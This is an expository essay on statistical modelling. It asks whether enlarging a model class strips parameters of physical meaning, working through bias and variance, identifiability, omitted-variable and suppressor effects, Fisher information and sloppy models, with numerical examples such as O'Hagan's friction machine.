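# Does a larger model class make parameters uninterpretable? Bias, variance and the physical meaning of parameters

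## Model classes, bias and variance, and what gives a parameter meaning

A scientific model is an equation or a computer program that turns inputs into a prediction. Nearly every model contains parameters, numbers that theory does not determine and that the modeller sets by fitting the model to measurements. Some parameters stand for something in the world, such as a mass, a friction coefficient or the rate of a chemical reaction. A neural network is a program made of layers of weighted sums, with up to billions of adjustable weights, and a single weight rarely seems to stand for anything.

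According to a common explanation, making a model more flexible, by enlarging the set of functions it can produce, brings its predictions closer to the truth on average (lowers their bias) but makes its parameters lose their meaning. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) gives a current version for physics. It argues that models with an easily understood structure can reproduce only a narrow range of functions, while the most flexible models offer little insight into how they reach a prediction. It helps to consider the claims about error and meaning separately, because the standard mathematics of prediction error does not involve the meaning of parameters.

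### Model classes

A model's class is the set of all functions it can produce as its parameters vary. For the straight line y = a + bx, the class is the set of lines given by all choices of a and b. The quadratic y = a + bx + cx² produces all of those lines when c = 0 and parabolas otherwise. The class of lines is therefore contained in the class of quadratics, and statisticians call two such classes nested. Gambhir and colleagues use a similar test to compare models in general, calling model A more expressive than model B if A can approximate at least every function that B can.

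Counting parameters is a poor substitute for this test. The model y = (a + b)x has two parameters but produces exactly the same functions as y = ax, which has one. Many pairs of classes are not nested, so neither is larger in the sense used here. Quadratics and sine waves, for example, each include functions that the other class cannot produce.

### Bias, variance and noise

Suppose that a measurement y at some input x equals f(x) + ε, where f is the true relationship and ε is random noise with mean zero and variance σ². A modeller collects a dataset and fits a function g to it. Another dataset would have given a slightly different g, so let m be the average of g over all the datasets that the modeller might have drawn. The error on a new measurement at x then splits into three pieces:

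y − g = ε + (f − m) + (m − g)

Now square both sides and average over datasets and over the new noise. All the cross products drop out. The noise in the new measurement has mean zero and is independent of the old data, which removes both products containing ε. The remaining product multiplies a fixed number, f − m, by a quantity that averages to zero. What is left is

expected squared error = σ² + (f − m)² + average of (g − m)²

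The term σ² is the noise, which would remain even if the modeller knew f exactly. The middle term is the squared bias, the part of the error that remains however many datasets the predictions are averaged over. The last term is the variance, which measures how much the prediction varies from one dataset to the next. *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* (2018) credits the decomposition to a 1992 paper by Geman and colleagues. The sum is specific to squared error, as *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) points out, and other measures of error do not separate as cleanly.

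Suppose the true relationship is y = x², with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best straight line is y = x − 1/6, which is too low by 1/6 at both ends and too high by 1/12 in the middle. Its squared bias averages 1/180. A quadratic has no bias but more variance. For a least-squares fit to n measurements, the variance of the prediction, averaged over the measured inputs, is the noise variance σ² times the number of parameters divided by n. This is 2σ²/n for the line and 3σ²/n for the quadratic, so the line predicts better, despite being the wrong model, until σ²/n falls below 1/180. That takes more than 180 measurements if σ = 1, and about a dozen if σ = 0.25.

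The claim is therefore right about bias if bias is averaged over the inputs and the larger class contains the smaller one. The closest function in the larger class is then at least as close to the truth as the closest in the smaller. Total error, however, can rise as the class grows. In the textbook U-shaped curve, it falls at first, then rises once the added variance outweighs the reduction in bias. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2019), in *Reconciling modern machine-learning practice and the classical bias–variance trade-off*, found that it can fall again in very large models.

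*Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) proves that the expected squared error of an estimated parameter is its squared bias plus its variance, alongside the corresponding result for predictions. The result for predictions also has a noise term, which is absent here because there is no new measurement to predict. A parameter's bias is the difference between its average estimate and its true value, so it is defined only if the parameter has a true value. A network's predictions have a bias in the ordinary sense, but a single weight inside the network usually does not, because nothing outside the network determines what the weight should be.

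### When a parameter stands for something

Statisticians regularly meet this problem in calibration, which means fitting a simulator to measurements, and they have terms for it. *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation* (Li and Xiong, 2026) divides parameters into physical parameters, which have a specific scientific meaning in the system being studied, and tuning parameters, which serve only to build the model. One of its physical parameters is climate sensitivity, a measure of how strongly the planet warms as carbon dioxide rises. A modeller cares about a tuning parameter's value only because it affects how well the model fits.

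A parameter has to meet three requirements before a scientist can read its estimate as a fact about the world.

**A parameter can refer to a quantity that exists outside the model.** O'Hagan (2016), in *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models*, imagines a machine that turns effort x into work y. The model is y = βx, but the real machine loses some effort to friction and follows y = 0.65x/(1 + 0.05x). β still has a true value, 0.65, because that is the real curve's slope at zero effort, which someone using an entirely different model could also measure. The true value is harder to define in his other example, where an object heats up and then cools. The model assumes exponential cooling, but the real cooling isn't exponential, so O'Hagan has to choose a feature of the real curve and declare that the cooling parameter refers to it.

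A short equation does not by itself give its parameters meaning. *On the definition and importance of interpretability in scientific machine learning* (Rowan and Doostan, 2025) uses the formula u = λ₁F − λ₂F², where F is the force on the end of a beam and u is how far the end moves. An engineer recognises an elastic response in the first term and a stiffening effect in the second. If F is instead hours of study and u is a test score, the coefficients correspond to no known mechanism.

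**Statisticians call a parameter identifiable if enough data could fix its value.** Schoukens and Ljung (2019), in *Nonlinear System Identification*, describe an electric motor with voltage as the input and shaft angle as the output. Its behaviour depends on the resistance of the winding, the friction, the rotor's moment of inertia and the magnetic field. These enter the equation only through two combined constants, so measurements of voltage and angle can determine those constants but not the resistance by itself. The resistance is still a real property of the winding, and an engineer could measure it directly with an ohmmeter.

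**Its estimate stays the same when conditions change.** The estimate of β in O'Hagan's machine fails this test. The true value is 0.65 throughout, but with unlimited data the estimate settles at 0.605 for efforts between 0.1 and 2, at 0.565 between 0.1 and 4, and at 0.529 between 2 and 6. More data reduces the uncertainty without removing the error: 91 measurements in the highest range give 0.528 with an uncertainty of only 0.007. The value an estimate settles on is called its pseudo-true value, and *Considering discrepancy when calibrating a mechanistic electrophysiology model* (2020) warns that the reported uncertainty describes confidence in this value and doesn't indicate where the true one lies.

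*Models as Approximations II* (2016) turns this into a test. If a regression model is correct, the quantity it estimates does not depend on how the inputs are distributed, so an analyst can give more weight to different parts of the data in turn and check whether the coefficient changes. According to *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (2020), economists have discussed the same property under the name of autonomy since Haavelmo's work of 1944. The paper adds that stability always holds relative to some set of changes. One would expect a friction coefficient to stay the same under a different load, for example, but not with a different oil.

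The machine example is hard to reconcile with the claim about flexibility. Its model has only one parameter, and the estimate of that parameter is wrong because the model class is too small to contain the real curve. With β = 0.529, predictions at efforts between 2 and 6 are within about 11 per cent of the truth, so β is adequate as a tuning parameter for someone who wants only those predictions. But as an estimate of the machine's efficiency at low effort, it is 19 per cent too low.

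A parameter can also be stable and easy to estimate without having a known physical meaning. Kepler found that the square of a planet's orbital period is proportional to the cube of the size of its orbit, with the same constant for every planet. Rowan and Doostan note that Kepler did not know why his laws held, and that Newton explained them some 70 years later. In Newton's mechanics, the constant depends on the product of the sun's mass and the gravitational constant, and the planets' orbits determine only that product, not the two factors separately.

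Engineers also sort models by where their equations come from. The equations of a white-box model come from physics, while those of a black-box model are general-purpose curves with no physical justification. Grey-box models lie between the two, though definitions vary. Schoukens and Ljung call a model off-white, or grey-box, if its physical equations contain an unknown constant that must be estimated from data, and they distinguish several darker greys. One of these covers models that use physics loosely. For example, an engineer predicting the water temperature in an electric heater might give the model the square of the voltage as an input, because heating depends on power. *Data-driven Modeling in Metrology* (2024) uses grey only for models that mix physical relationships with more abstract ones, such as a line fitted to a cloud of points, and notes that the line's parameters can still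 have a physical interpretation.

You can't infer a model's size from whether it is white-box, grey-box or black-box. A white-box model may contain thousands of differential equations. The parameter estimates of a white or light-grey model may still be poor, since any flaw in the physics can corrupt them, as Schoukens and Ljung warn and O'Hagan's machine illustrates.

### Three things called interpretability

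The part of the claim about meaning is usually stated as "flexible models are less interpretable", and "interpretable" can refer to at least three properties.

One sense of interpretability is the property discussed above, that the parameters stand for real quantities. *Parametric Matrix Models for Emulation in Nuclear and Many-Body Physics* (2026) defines the term in roughly this way and gives a network fitted to the binding energies of atomic nuclei as a counterexample, because its parameters correspond to no physical constants. A second sense is that the model is small enough for a person to carry out every step of its calculation in reasonable time, which Lipton (2016) calls simulatability in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. The third is post-hoc explanation, in which somebody uses a separate method to give a useful account of an output afterwards, without following the calculation.

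Lipton also has a category for models in which each part has an intuitive explanation. This is a weaker requirement than having physical parameters, because "the strength of association between this input and the output" counts as an intuitive explanation. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses Lipton's categories, and applies them to models that add up a separate curve for each input. A reader can inspect each curve even when the whole model is too complicated to compute by hand.

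Gambhir and colleagues make a related distinction between a model's structure, which they call interpretability, and its connection with scientific knowledge, which they call explainability. The trade-off they describe between interpretability and flexibility is about structure, and they say that a highly complex model is uninterpretable "by definition". On that reading, the claim is safe but close to a truism, and it leaves open whether one parameter inside a large model can still stand for a mass or a rate. They also argue for a separate conflict between explainability and the ability to fit arbitrary data, where the answer depends much more on the case.

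Parameters can have physical meaning in a model too large for a person to grasp as a whole, and can lack it in a small model. For example, a linear model could predict the weight of a lorry's cargo from the number of items of each kind on board. With a thousand kinds of item, it would have a thousand parameters, each the weight of one item, which anyone can check on a scale. Data from enough sufficiently different loads would determine all of them, yet no person could take in the whole model at once. Lipton argues more generally that linear models are not intrinsically interpretable, and that one with enough inputs may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

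Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, give an example in which the more flexible model can only be explained post hoc. They first predict Portuguese pupils' mathematics grades, on a scale of 0 to 20, with a straight line: 10.46 plus 0.77 for each point by which the pupil's grade in Portuguese exceeds the average. Both numbers are easy to interpret. A three-layer network reduces the mean squared error on new pupils from 16.0 to 8.9, but its weights have no simple interpretation, since a large weight may raise, lower or not change the prediction, depending on all the other weights. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of flexibility, because the line used only the Portuguese grade, while the network also used all the other information about the pupils. By averaging the network's predictions at each Portuguese grade,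 they could still describe what it had learned. The two grades are strongly related for Portuguese grades between about 8 and 17, and the data outside that range are too sparse to say much.

A physical simulator can have parameters with a recognisable physical meaning and still be poorly understood. *Simulating is not always understanding* (Gelens, Fábregas-Tejeda and colleagues, 2026) discusses programs that simulate an entire bacterium, following individual kinds of molecule through a complete cell cycle. The parameters include reaction rates and other quantities that biologists recognise, although many of the values are borrowed from related organisms or from experiments under other conditions. Nobody could run such a program by hand, and comparatively little work has gone into finding out why the simulated cells behave as they do. Size alone is not the obstacle, because researchers can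 systematically study other simulations reviewed in the article that contain hundreds of thousands of protein filaments and molecular motors. A handful of parameters governs the behaviour of those simulations, and many of these parameters can be measured in experiments on single molecules.

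## How one physical parameter changes as terms are added

O'Hagan's machine has a single physical parameter, β, which is easy to follow as the model grows. The machine's real curve is f(x) = 0.65x/(1 + 0.05x). The true value of β is the curve's slope at zero effort, 0.65, the rate of conversion without losses.

### Fitting a straight line

O'Hagan fitted the model y = βx to samples of 11, 31 and 91 noisy measurements, with efforts spread evenly over one of three ranges. The table gives his estimates of β, with standard errors in brackets. A standard error is how much an estimate typically varies from one dataset to the next.

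| Measurements | Efforts 0.1 to 2 | Efforts 0.1 to 4 | Efforts 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
| 31 | 0.656 (0.038) | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.529 (0.011) |
| 91 | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
| Unlimited | 0.605 | 0.565 | 0.529 |

Only one of the nine finite samples gives an estimate close to 0.65, and it does so by chance. In the lowest range, the estimate is 0.656 with 31 measurements but 0.611 with 91, and it approaches 0.605 as more are added. In the highest range, the true value is 5 standard errors above the estimate from 11 measurements and 17 above the estimate from 91. An analyst who trusted the model would conclude from those 91 measurements that β almost certainly lies between 0.51 and 0.55.

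Checking the fit would not help much. The standard errors imply that noise shifts a typical measurement by about 0.25, while the best line for efforts between 0 and 4 typically misses the real curve by only 0.045. O'Hagan says that even here it takes a lot of data to see any curvature.

The lowest range gives the least biased β, but a shorter range does not always make parameters less biased. In O'Hagan's heating and cooling example, which fits two parameters to 91 measurements, extending the measurements from time 1 to time 4 makes the estimated heating rate less accurate and the cooling parameter more accurate. The true values are 10 for the heating rate and 0.413 for the cooling parameter. When the measurements run to time 1, the estimates are 10.6 and 0.16. When they run to time 4, the estimates are 12.8 and 0.40.

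### The value on which the estimate settles

The last row of the table contains pseudo-true values. *Inference for misspecified models* gives the general rule for maximum likelihood, the method of choosing the parameter value that makes the observed data most probable. Suppose the data come from a distribution with density g, and the model can produce only densities p_θ, none of which equals g. As data accumulate, the estimate converges to the θ that minimises

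average of log(g / p_θ), taken over data from g

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two distributions match and positive otherwise, so the pseudo-true value gives the closest distribution that the model can produce. The divergence is an average over the data, so how close a distribution is depends partly on where the experimenter takes measurements.

If the model assumes normally distributed noise of constant size, minimising the divergence amounts to minimising the average squared misfit. For the line through the origin, the result is

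β* = (average of x·f(x)) / (average of x²)

The pseudo-true value is a weighted average of f(x)/x, with weights proportional to x². Here f(x)/x is the machine's actual efficiency, the work obtained per unit of effort, which falls from 0.65 near zero effort to 0.54 at an effort of 4 and 0.50 at 6. For efforts between 0 and 4, the pseudo-true value is 0.566, which is the actual efficiency at an effort of about 3. For efforts between 2 and 6, it equals the actual efficiency at an effort of about 4.6.

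So the fitted β describes the machine, but as an average over the tested efforts rather than the slope at zero. Buja, Berk and colleagues (2016) build a theory of regression on this view in *Models as Approximations, Part I*. They treat a coefficient as a summary of the joint distribution of inputs and outputs, much as a mean summarises a single variable. The summary exists even if the true relationship is not a straight line, but its value then depends on which inputs the researcher sampled.

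The statistician David Freedman objected in 2006 that he saw little reason to calculate the uncertainty of an estimate of the "wrong parameter". Buja and colleagues reply that the parameter only needs a useful interpretation. They point out that the slope of a fitted line is a weighted average of the slopes between all pairs of data points, with more weight on pairs that are further apart. This interpretation is useful for describing how y varies with x in a particular population. It does not help an engineer who wants the machine's loss-free rate, which is 0.65, because the estimate is still 0.529.

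Treating such a summary as a constant of nature can lead to false conclusions about differences between groups. Berk, Buja and colleagues (2018), in *Assumption Lean Regression*, imagine an industry in which income rises with education along the same curve for men and women. If the men and women have different levels of education, separate straight-line fits will have different slopes. An analyst might conclude that employers reward education differently by sex, when the two groups are only on different parts of the same curve. Likewise, trials of the same education subsidy in two places can appear to find different effects because people in one place already had more schooling.

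Misspecification can also make the standard error wrong. If the true relationship is curved, two datasets with different inputs give different fitted lines even without measurement noise. In the machine, with efforts drawn at random between 0 and 4 and no noise, estimates of β from 11 measurements would still vary by about 0.007. The usual formula for the standard error doesn't handle this variation correctly. Buja and colleagues give an example from a regression of homelessness on the characteristics of 505 census tracts in Los Angeles. The coefficient for the percentage of industrial property is 0.905, with a usual standard error of 0.321, so the effect looks well established. A standard error that allows for curvature and uneven noise is 0.592, which makes the evidence weak.

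Berk and colleagues warn that searching through many inputs and transformations can overfit the data and invalidate the usual tests afterwards. They add that a theory may require a particular equation even though it fits poorly. The modeller avoids the first problem by choosing the extra terms before seeing the data, as in the following calculation.

### Adding x² and x³

Suppose the modeller replaces the line with y = βx + γx², and then adds a cubic term. The calculation below extends O'Hagan's example and is not part of his talk. It assumes that efforts are spread evenly between 0 and 4 and that the noise has constant size.

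The curves x² and x³ are both flat at x = 0, so in all three models β is the slope of the fitted curve at zero effort, and its true value remains 0.65.

With unlimited data, least squares chooses β and γ so that the remaining misfit averages to zero when multiplied by x, and also when multiplied by x². For efforts between 0 and 4, the averages of x², x³ and x⁴ are 16/3, 16 and 51.2. The average of x·f(x) is 3.0180 and that of x²·f(x) is 8.9729. The two conditions are then

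(16/3)β + 16γ = 3.0180

16β + 51.2γ = 8.9729

and their solution is β = 0.642 and γ = −0.025. The same method with a cubic term gives β = 0.649.

Compared with the model that has x alone, the standard error of β is 4 times as large when x² is added and 10 times as large when both x² and x³ are added. I applied these factors to O'Hagan's standard errors for the one-term model, which are 0.029 with 11 measurements and 0.012 with 91. (His effort values began at 0.1 instead of 0, which makes little difference.) The root mean squared error in the last two columns is the square root of the sum of the squared bias and the squared standard error.

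| Terms in the model | β with unlimited data | Bias of β | Standard error, relative to one term | Root mean squared error, 11 measurements | Root mean squared error, 91 measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.566 | −0.084 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.085 |
| x, x² | 0.642 | −0.008 | 4 | 0.12 | 0.049 |
| x, x², x³ | 0.649 | −0.0006 | 10 | 0.29 | 0.12 |

With 11 measurements, the straight line gives the most accurate β of the three models, despite its bias. With 91, the quadratic is clearly more accurate than the line. The two are equally accurate at between 20 and 28 measurements, depending on which of O'Hagan's two standard errors the extrapolation uses. The cubic becomes more accurate than the quadratic only after 12,000 to 17,000 measurements, because the quadratic has so little bias.

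More data can offset the extra variance, because the standard error halves each time the number of measurements quadruples. Taking more measurements over this range does not change the bias, so the root mean squared error of the one-term model never falls below 0.084.

The larger class also makes β less dependent on where the modeller takes the measurements. Over O'Hagan's three ranges, β settles at 0.605, 0.566 and 0.529 in the one-term model and at 0.648, 0.642 and 0.631 in the quadratic, so the spread shrinks from 0.076 to 0.017. *Models as Approximations — Part II* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2016) requires this stability of a well-specified coefficient. Adding a tuning parameter has therefore made β behave more like a property of the machine, which is the opposite of what one would expect if flexibility always removed meaning.

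A modeller could instead keep the straight line and measure only at low effort, where the curve is nearly straight. The bias would fall to the quadratic's 0.008 only if the efforts stayed below about 0.33. The work done at such low efforts is small compared with the noise, so with the same number of measurements, the standard error would be 12 times that of the line fitted between 0 and 4. The quadratic's standard error is 4 times that of the same line.

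If the modeller knew how the losses arise, the natural choice would be y = βx/(1 + κx), with κ as a second physical parameter. This class contains the real machine, so β converges to exactly 0.65. By the usual large-sample approximation, its standard error is about 4.8 times that in the one-term model, slightly larger than in the quadratic. With 91 measurements, β is therefore a little more accurate in the quadratic (root mean squared error 0.049) than in the correct equation (0.058). The correct equation becomes the better choice somewhere between 1,000 and 1,500 measurements. Another advantage is that κ also has a physical meaning, whereas γ only roughly describes the bend in the curve.

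### Why a coefficient changes when terms join it

The coefficient of x in the one-term model and the coefficient of x in the quadratic have the same symbol, but they are different quantities. The omitted-variable formula connects them. If the longer model has coefficients β on x and γ on a second term z, then leaving out z gives x the coefficient

β_short = β + γδ

where δ is the slope from fitting z to x. In the machine, z is x², and fitting x² to x through the origin over efforts between 0 and 4 gives δ = 3. The formula yields 0.642 − 0.0254 × 3 = 0.566, as in the table. The short model has no other way to represent the downward bend, so β absorbs it.

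The formula also shows when leaving out a term is worthwhile. If the longer model is exactly right, dropping z biases the estimate of β by γδ and reduces its variance by δ² times the variance of the estimate of γ. The short model then estimates β more accurately only if the true γ is smaller in size than the standard error of its estimate. The same condition determines whether the short model predicts better on average over the measured inputs, so in this case the model with the more accurate β also gives the better predictions.

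The standard errors grow because x and x² are hard to tell apart over a limited range. Buja and colleagues give the standard result that the coefficient of x in a model with other terms can be found by subtracting from x its best fit by those terms, then fitting y to the remainder. The squared standard error is the noise variance divided by the sum of squares of that remainder. Between 0 and 4, a multiple of x² reproduces 15/16 of the sum of squares of x. The remaining 1/16 makes the variance of β 16 times as large, and its standard error 4 times as large, compared with a model containing x alone. Fitting x with both x² and x³ leaves 1/100, and adding x⁴ leaves 1/400. Statisticians call the factors 16, 100 and 400 variance inflation factors.

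Writing the quadratic differently avoids the inflation but changes the meaning of the coefficient. The model y = bx + γ(x² − 3x) produces exactly the same curves as βx + γx². The product of x and x² − 3x averages to zero over this range, so b has the same value, 0.566, and the same small standard error as in the one-term model. The slope at zero is now b − 3γ, which has the earlier value of 0.642 and the larger standard error. Whether enlarging a class improves a parameter therefore depends on which feature of the curve the parameter refers to.

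Adding a term can also move a parameter away from its physical value. If the modeller adds a constant to the line, giving y = a + βx, the best prediction can't get worse, because the new class still contains every line through the origin. The typical misfit falls from 0.045 to 0.029. But β goes from 0.566 to 0.540, further from its physical value of 0.65, and its standard error doubles. The constant lets the line start above zero and follow the average slope over the whole range, which is lower than the slope at the start. Someone who knows that zero effort produces zero work would not add it. The terms x² and x³ help because they represent the bend while the curve still passes through the origin with slope β, which is what gives β its meaning. A free-form correction might not preserve this, because it could have its own slope at zero.

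Outside the laboratory, the terms that join a model are usually other measured variables. Berk and colleagues point out that the coefficient of one variable can even change sign when another enters. *Simpson's Paradox, Lord's Paradox, and Suppression Effects are the same phenomenon* gives the formula for two inputs, with all variables rescaled to have a variance of one:

β₁ = (r_y1 − r_12 r_y2) / (1 − r_12²)

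Here r_y1 and r_y2 are the correlations of each input with the outcome, and r_12 is the correlation between the inputs. In the paper's example, the outcome is an adult's blood pressure and the inputs are birth weight and current weight. Birth weight has a weak negative correlation with blood pressure. Suppose, for illustration, that this correlation is −0.05, and that current weight has a correlation of 0.4 with blood pressure and 0.3 with birth weight. The coefficient of birth weight is then −0.05 in a model without current weight and −0.19 in a model with it.

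Both numbers can be correct. The first comes from comparing adults who had different birth weights, whatever they weigh now. The second comes from comparing adults of the same current weight, so those who were lighter at birth have gained more since. The regression alone can't show whether either number is the effect of birth weight itself, because that depends on how growth influences blood pressure.

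### Suppressor variables

The formula for two inputs gives a nonzero β₁ even if r_y1 is zero, provided the inputs are correlated with each other and the second is correlated with the outcome. An input that is uncorrelated with the outcome but improves the fit when added to the model is called a suppressor variable.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give a simple example with two channels of brain recordings. The first channel records the signal of interest, s, plus a disturbance d such as the heartbeat. The second records only the disturbance. The task is to recover the signal:

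x₁ = s + d,  x₂ = d,  y = s

The solution is y = x₁ − x₂. The second channel contains none of the signal, yet its weight of −1 is as large in magnitude as the first channel's. This happens even though the model class contains the true relationship, the predictions are perfect and there are only two weights.

If s and d are independent and have equal variance, a model with only the first channel gives it a weight of 1/2 and leaves half the variance of y unexplained, because it can't subtract the second channel. The omitted-variable formula gives the same weight, 1 + (−1) × 1/2, because fitting d to s + d gives a slope of 1/2.

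In a second example by Haufe and colleagues, a linear classifier distinguishes two experimental conditions using two channels. The first channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the condition, and the second 0.04. The best combination of the two reaches 0.92, and it gives the second channel twice the weight of the first. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who treated such weights as a map of brain function might cut in the wrong place.

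Their remedy for linear models is to convert the weights of a backward model into those of a forward model. A forward model expresses the recordings in terms of the underlying signal, so each coefficient shows how strongly the signal appears in a channel. A backward model recovers the signal from the recordings, and its weights also have to cancel disturbances. The conversion uses the covariance of each channel with the model's output. In the heartbeat example, the output is s, and its covariance is the variance of s with the first channel and zero with the second, which correctly shows that only the first channel contains the signal. A brain-imaging study, *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*, applies this conversion to a 400-by-400 array of connections because the raw weights can't be read directly.

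A suppressor can receive a small weight. If the second channel has its own independent noise with the same variance as the disturbance, the best weights become 2/3 and −1/3. If that noise variance is four times as large, they become 5/9 and −1/9. The effect is strongest when one input measures a disturbance cleanly and another contains a lot of it.

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2022) gives a medical example. Suppose a blood marker indicates a disease, its normal level differs between men and women, and the disease is equally common in both. An accurate model will subtract the normal level for each sex from the measured level, so it will give sex a weight. A doctor who reads the weights as risk factors would wrongly conclude that sex is related to the disease. The paper takes such cases to refute the common view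 that linear models are easy to interpret.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, go further and call the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability misleading, because even simple models are ambiguous to anyone who doesn't know how the data arose. They accept that a model with few inputs leaves less to investigate. The examples support the claim that a small model can mislead, but they don't show that size makes no difference. With two channels, someone who knows that the second picks up only the heartbeat can work out what its weight does in one line of algebra.

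That weight corresponds to a physical quantity. In the general version by Wilming and colleagues, the disturbance enters the first channel with strength d₁ and the second with strength d₂, and the weight of the second channel divided by that of the first is −d₁/d₂. An engineer could check this ratio by recording the heartbeat while the signal is absent. The ratio describes how the two channels pick up the heartbeat, so a reader who takes it as a fact about the brain signal misinterprets a correct number.

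## Models with many physical parameters that data cannot separate

In the heartbeat example, the data determine both weights exactly, but people may misinterpret them. A different problem arises when the equations are correct and every parameter represents a real quantity, but the data barely constrain many of their values. This problem is common in biology, where a model of a single signalling pathway can need dozens of reaction rates.

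### Structural and practical identifiability

Suppose a drug leaves the blood through the kidneys at a rate p and through the liver at a rate q. If its concentration starts at 1, then after t hours it is

x(t) = e^(−(p + q)t)

Blood samples can determine only the sum of the two rates, p + q. For example, the curve is exactly the same whether both rates are 0.1 per hour or p is 0.02 and q is 0.18. *A Tutorial on Symbolic Structural Identifiability Analysis of ODE Models in Julia* (Alsammani, 2026) gives a similar example, dx/dt = −pqx, in which only the product pq affects the output.

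Parameters like these are structurally non-identifiable, meaning that different values produce identical output even with continuous, noise-free measurements. More blood samples therefore can't help. *Observability and Structural Identifiability of Nonlinear Biological Systems* (2018) explains that the experimenter has to measure something else or change the model. Here, collecting urine would be enough, because the fraction of the dose that ends up in the urine is p/(p + q). That fraction and the sum p + q together determine both rates.

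Sometimes the data fit a few separate values of a parameter instead of a continuous range. If two substances start in equal amounts and decay at different rates, measurements of the total determine the two rates but not which substance decays at which rate. Alsammani calls such parameters locally but not globally identifiable.

Practical identifiability concerns the finite, noisy data that an experimenter actually has. If the urine measurement is very rough, p is structurally identifiable but still poorly known. According to *A Systematic Computational Framework for Practical Identifiability Analysis in Mathematical Models* (2025), the concept has no universally accepted mathematical definition. Wieland, Hauber and colleagues (2021), in *On structural and practical identifiability*, require every parameter to have a finite confidence interval. This standard is lenient because an interval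 from 0.001 to 1,000 would pass.

Wieland and colleagues recommend the profile likelihood for finding a parameter's confidence interval. The modeller fixes the parameter at a series of values, refits all the others each time, and plots how much worse the fit becomes. For a structurally non-identifiable parameter the plot is flat, because the other parameters compensate completely. If the misfit crosses the confidence threshold on only one side of the best value, the data bound the parameter only in that direction.

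### What Fisher information measures

The Fisher information matrix is a faster but more approximate tool. Its entry for parameters θ_i and θ_j is

F_ij = −average of ∂² log P / ∂θ_i ∂θ_j

where P is the probability that the model assigns to the data. For independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, this becomes

F_ij = sum over measurements of (∂y/∂θ_i)(∂y/∂θ_j) / σ²

Each derivative is a sensitivity, the change in a predicted measurement per small change in a parameter. In the drug example, the sensitivities to p and q are equal in each blood sample, both being −t·e^(−(p + q)t), so all four entries of the matrix are the same number, c.

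Each eigenvector of the matrix is a direction in parameter space, and its eigenvalue is the amount of information the data contain about movement in that direction. The eigenvalue is 2c for raising p and q by the same amount, and zero for raising p while lowering q by the same amount. The standard error along a direction is approximately one divided by the square root of its eigenvalue, so the data do not constrain a direction whose eigenvalue is zero.

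With hourly blood samples for a day and noise of 0.01, the large eigenvalue is about 620,000, and the estimate of p + q is 0.200 with a standard error of 0.002. Adding a urine measurement that gives the excreted fraction with a standard error of 0.2 raises the other eigenvalue from zero to about 310. The difference p − q then has a standard error of 0.08, and the estimate of each rate is 0.10 with a standard error of 0.04.

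The poorly known difference has no effect on the blood concentration after another dose, so that prediction is still precise. It has a large effect on the concentration if the patient's kidneys fail, because the drug then leaves the blood only at rate q. The predicted concentration after 10 hours is 0.37 if q is 0.10, but 0.55 if q is 0.06 and 0.25 if q is 0.14.

In models that are nonlinear in their parameters, the matrix describes only the neighbourhood of the best estimate. Wieland and colleagues show an example where it gives a finite interval for a parameter that the data bound on only one side.

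### Sloppy models

*Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models* (Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues, 2007) calculated these eigenvalues for 17 published models of cell cycles, circadian rhythms, metabolism and signalling. The models had between about 10 and more than 200 parameters. The paper used each model's published parameter values to simulate data for every kind of molecule in the model. It took the logarithms of the parameters to compare proportional changes.

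In every model the eigenvalues spanned many orders of magnitude. In all but one, the largest was more than a million times the smallest, so the least certain combination of parameters was more than 1,000 times as uncertain as the most certain one. The eigenvalues were spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, with no gap between important and unimportant combinations. Most combinations also involved many parameters, so a modeller could not simply delete a few unimportant parameters. Models with this pattern are called sloppy.

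Gutenkunst and colleagues then estimated how precisely a large and unusually good dataset would determine the parameters. They assumed 100 measurements per parameter, each with a 10 per cent error, and a model that was exactly right. In most of the models, many parameters still had a 95 per cent confidence interval whose upper end was more than twice its lower end.

One of the 17 models describes how growth factors signal inside a line of rat cells. Brown and colleagues had earlier fitted its 48 parameters to 68 data points from 14 experiments. The 95 per cent interval for every parameter spanned more than a factor of 50. Even so, the model predicted within a narrow range how active the protein Erk would be over time if one branch of the pathway were blocked. Experiments confirmed some of the model's predictions about interventions.

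Gutenkunst and colleagues concluded that modellers should focus on the quality of predictions rather than of parameter values. But they warned that a model can predict well and still be wrong in important ways. For example, one pathway with adjusted parameters might stand in for two parallel pathways in the real cell, and its fitted rates would describe neither.

### Why a few combinations can be enough

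In *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models* (2013), Machta, Chachra and colleagues looked for the same pattern in physics, where theorists already understand why microscopic details stop mattering. One of their models has particles hopping along a line of sites. Seven parameters give the probabilities that a particle stays put or moves one, two or three sites in either direction.

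If the experimenter observes the particles after a single step, the fraction at each site gives each probability separately, and all seven eigenvalues are equal. After more steps, the eigenvalues spread over many orders of magnitude. The best-determined combination of probabilities is then the rate at which the total number of particles changes, followed by the average drift and the diffusion constant, which measures how fast the particles spread. The remaining combinations affect only finer details of the distribution's shape.

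A small calculation shows how the information disappears. In one system, particles move one site left or right with probability 0.4 each at every step. In another, they move one site with probability 0.2 each way and two sites with probability 0.05 each way. After one step the systems are easy to tell apart, because only the second has particles two sites from the start. But the variance per step is 0.8 in both, so after 100 steps both distributions are close to the same bell curve, and their heights at the centre differ by only about 0.2 per cent.

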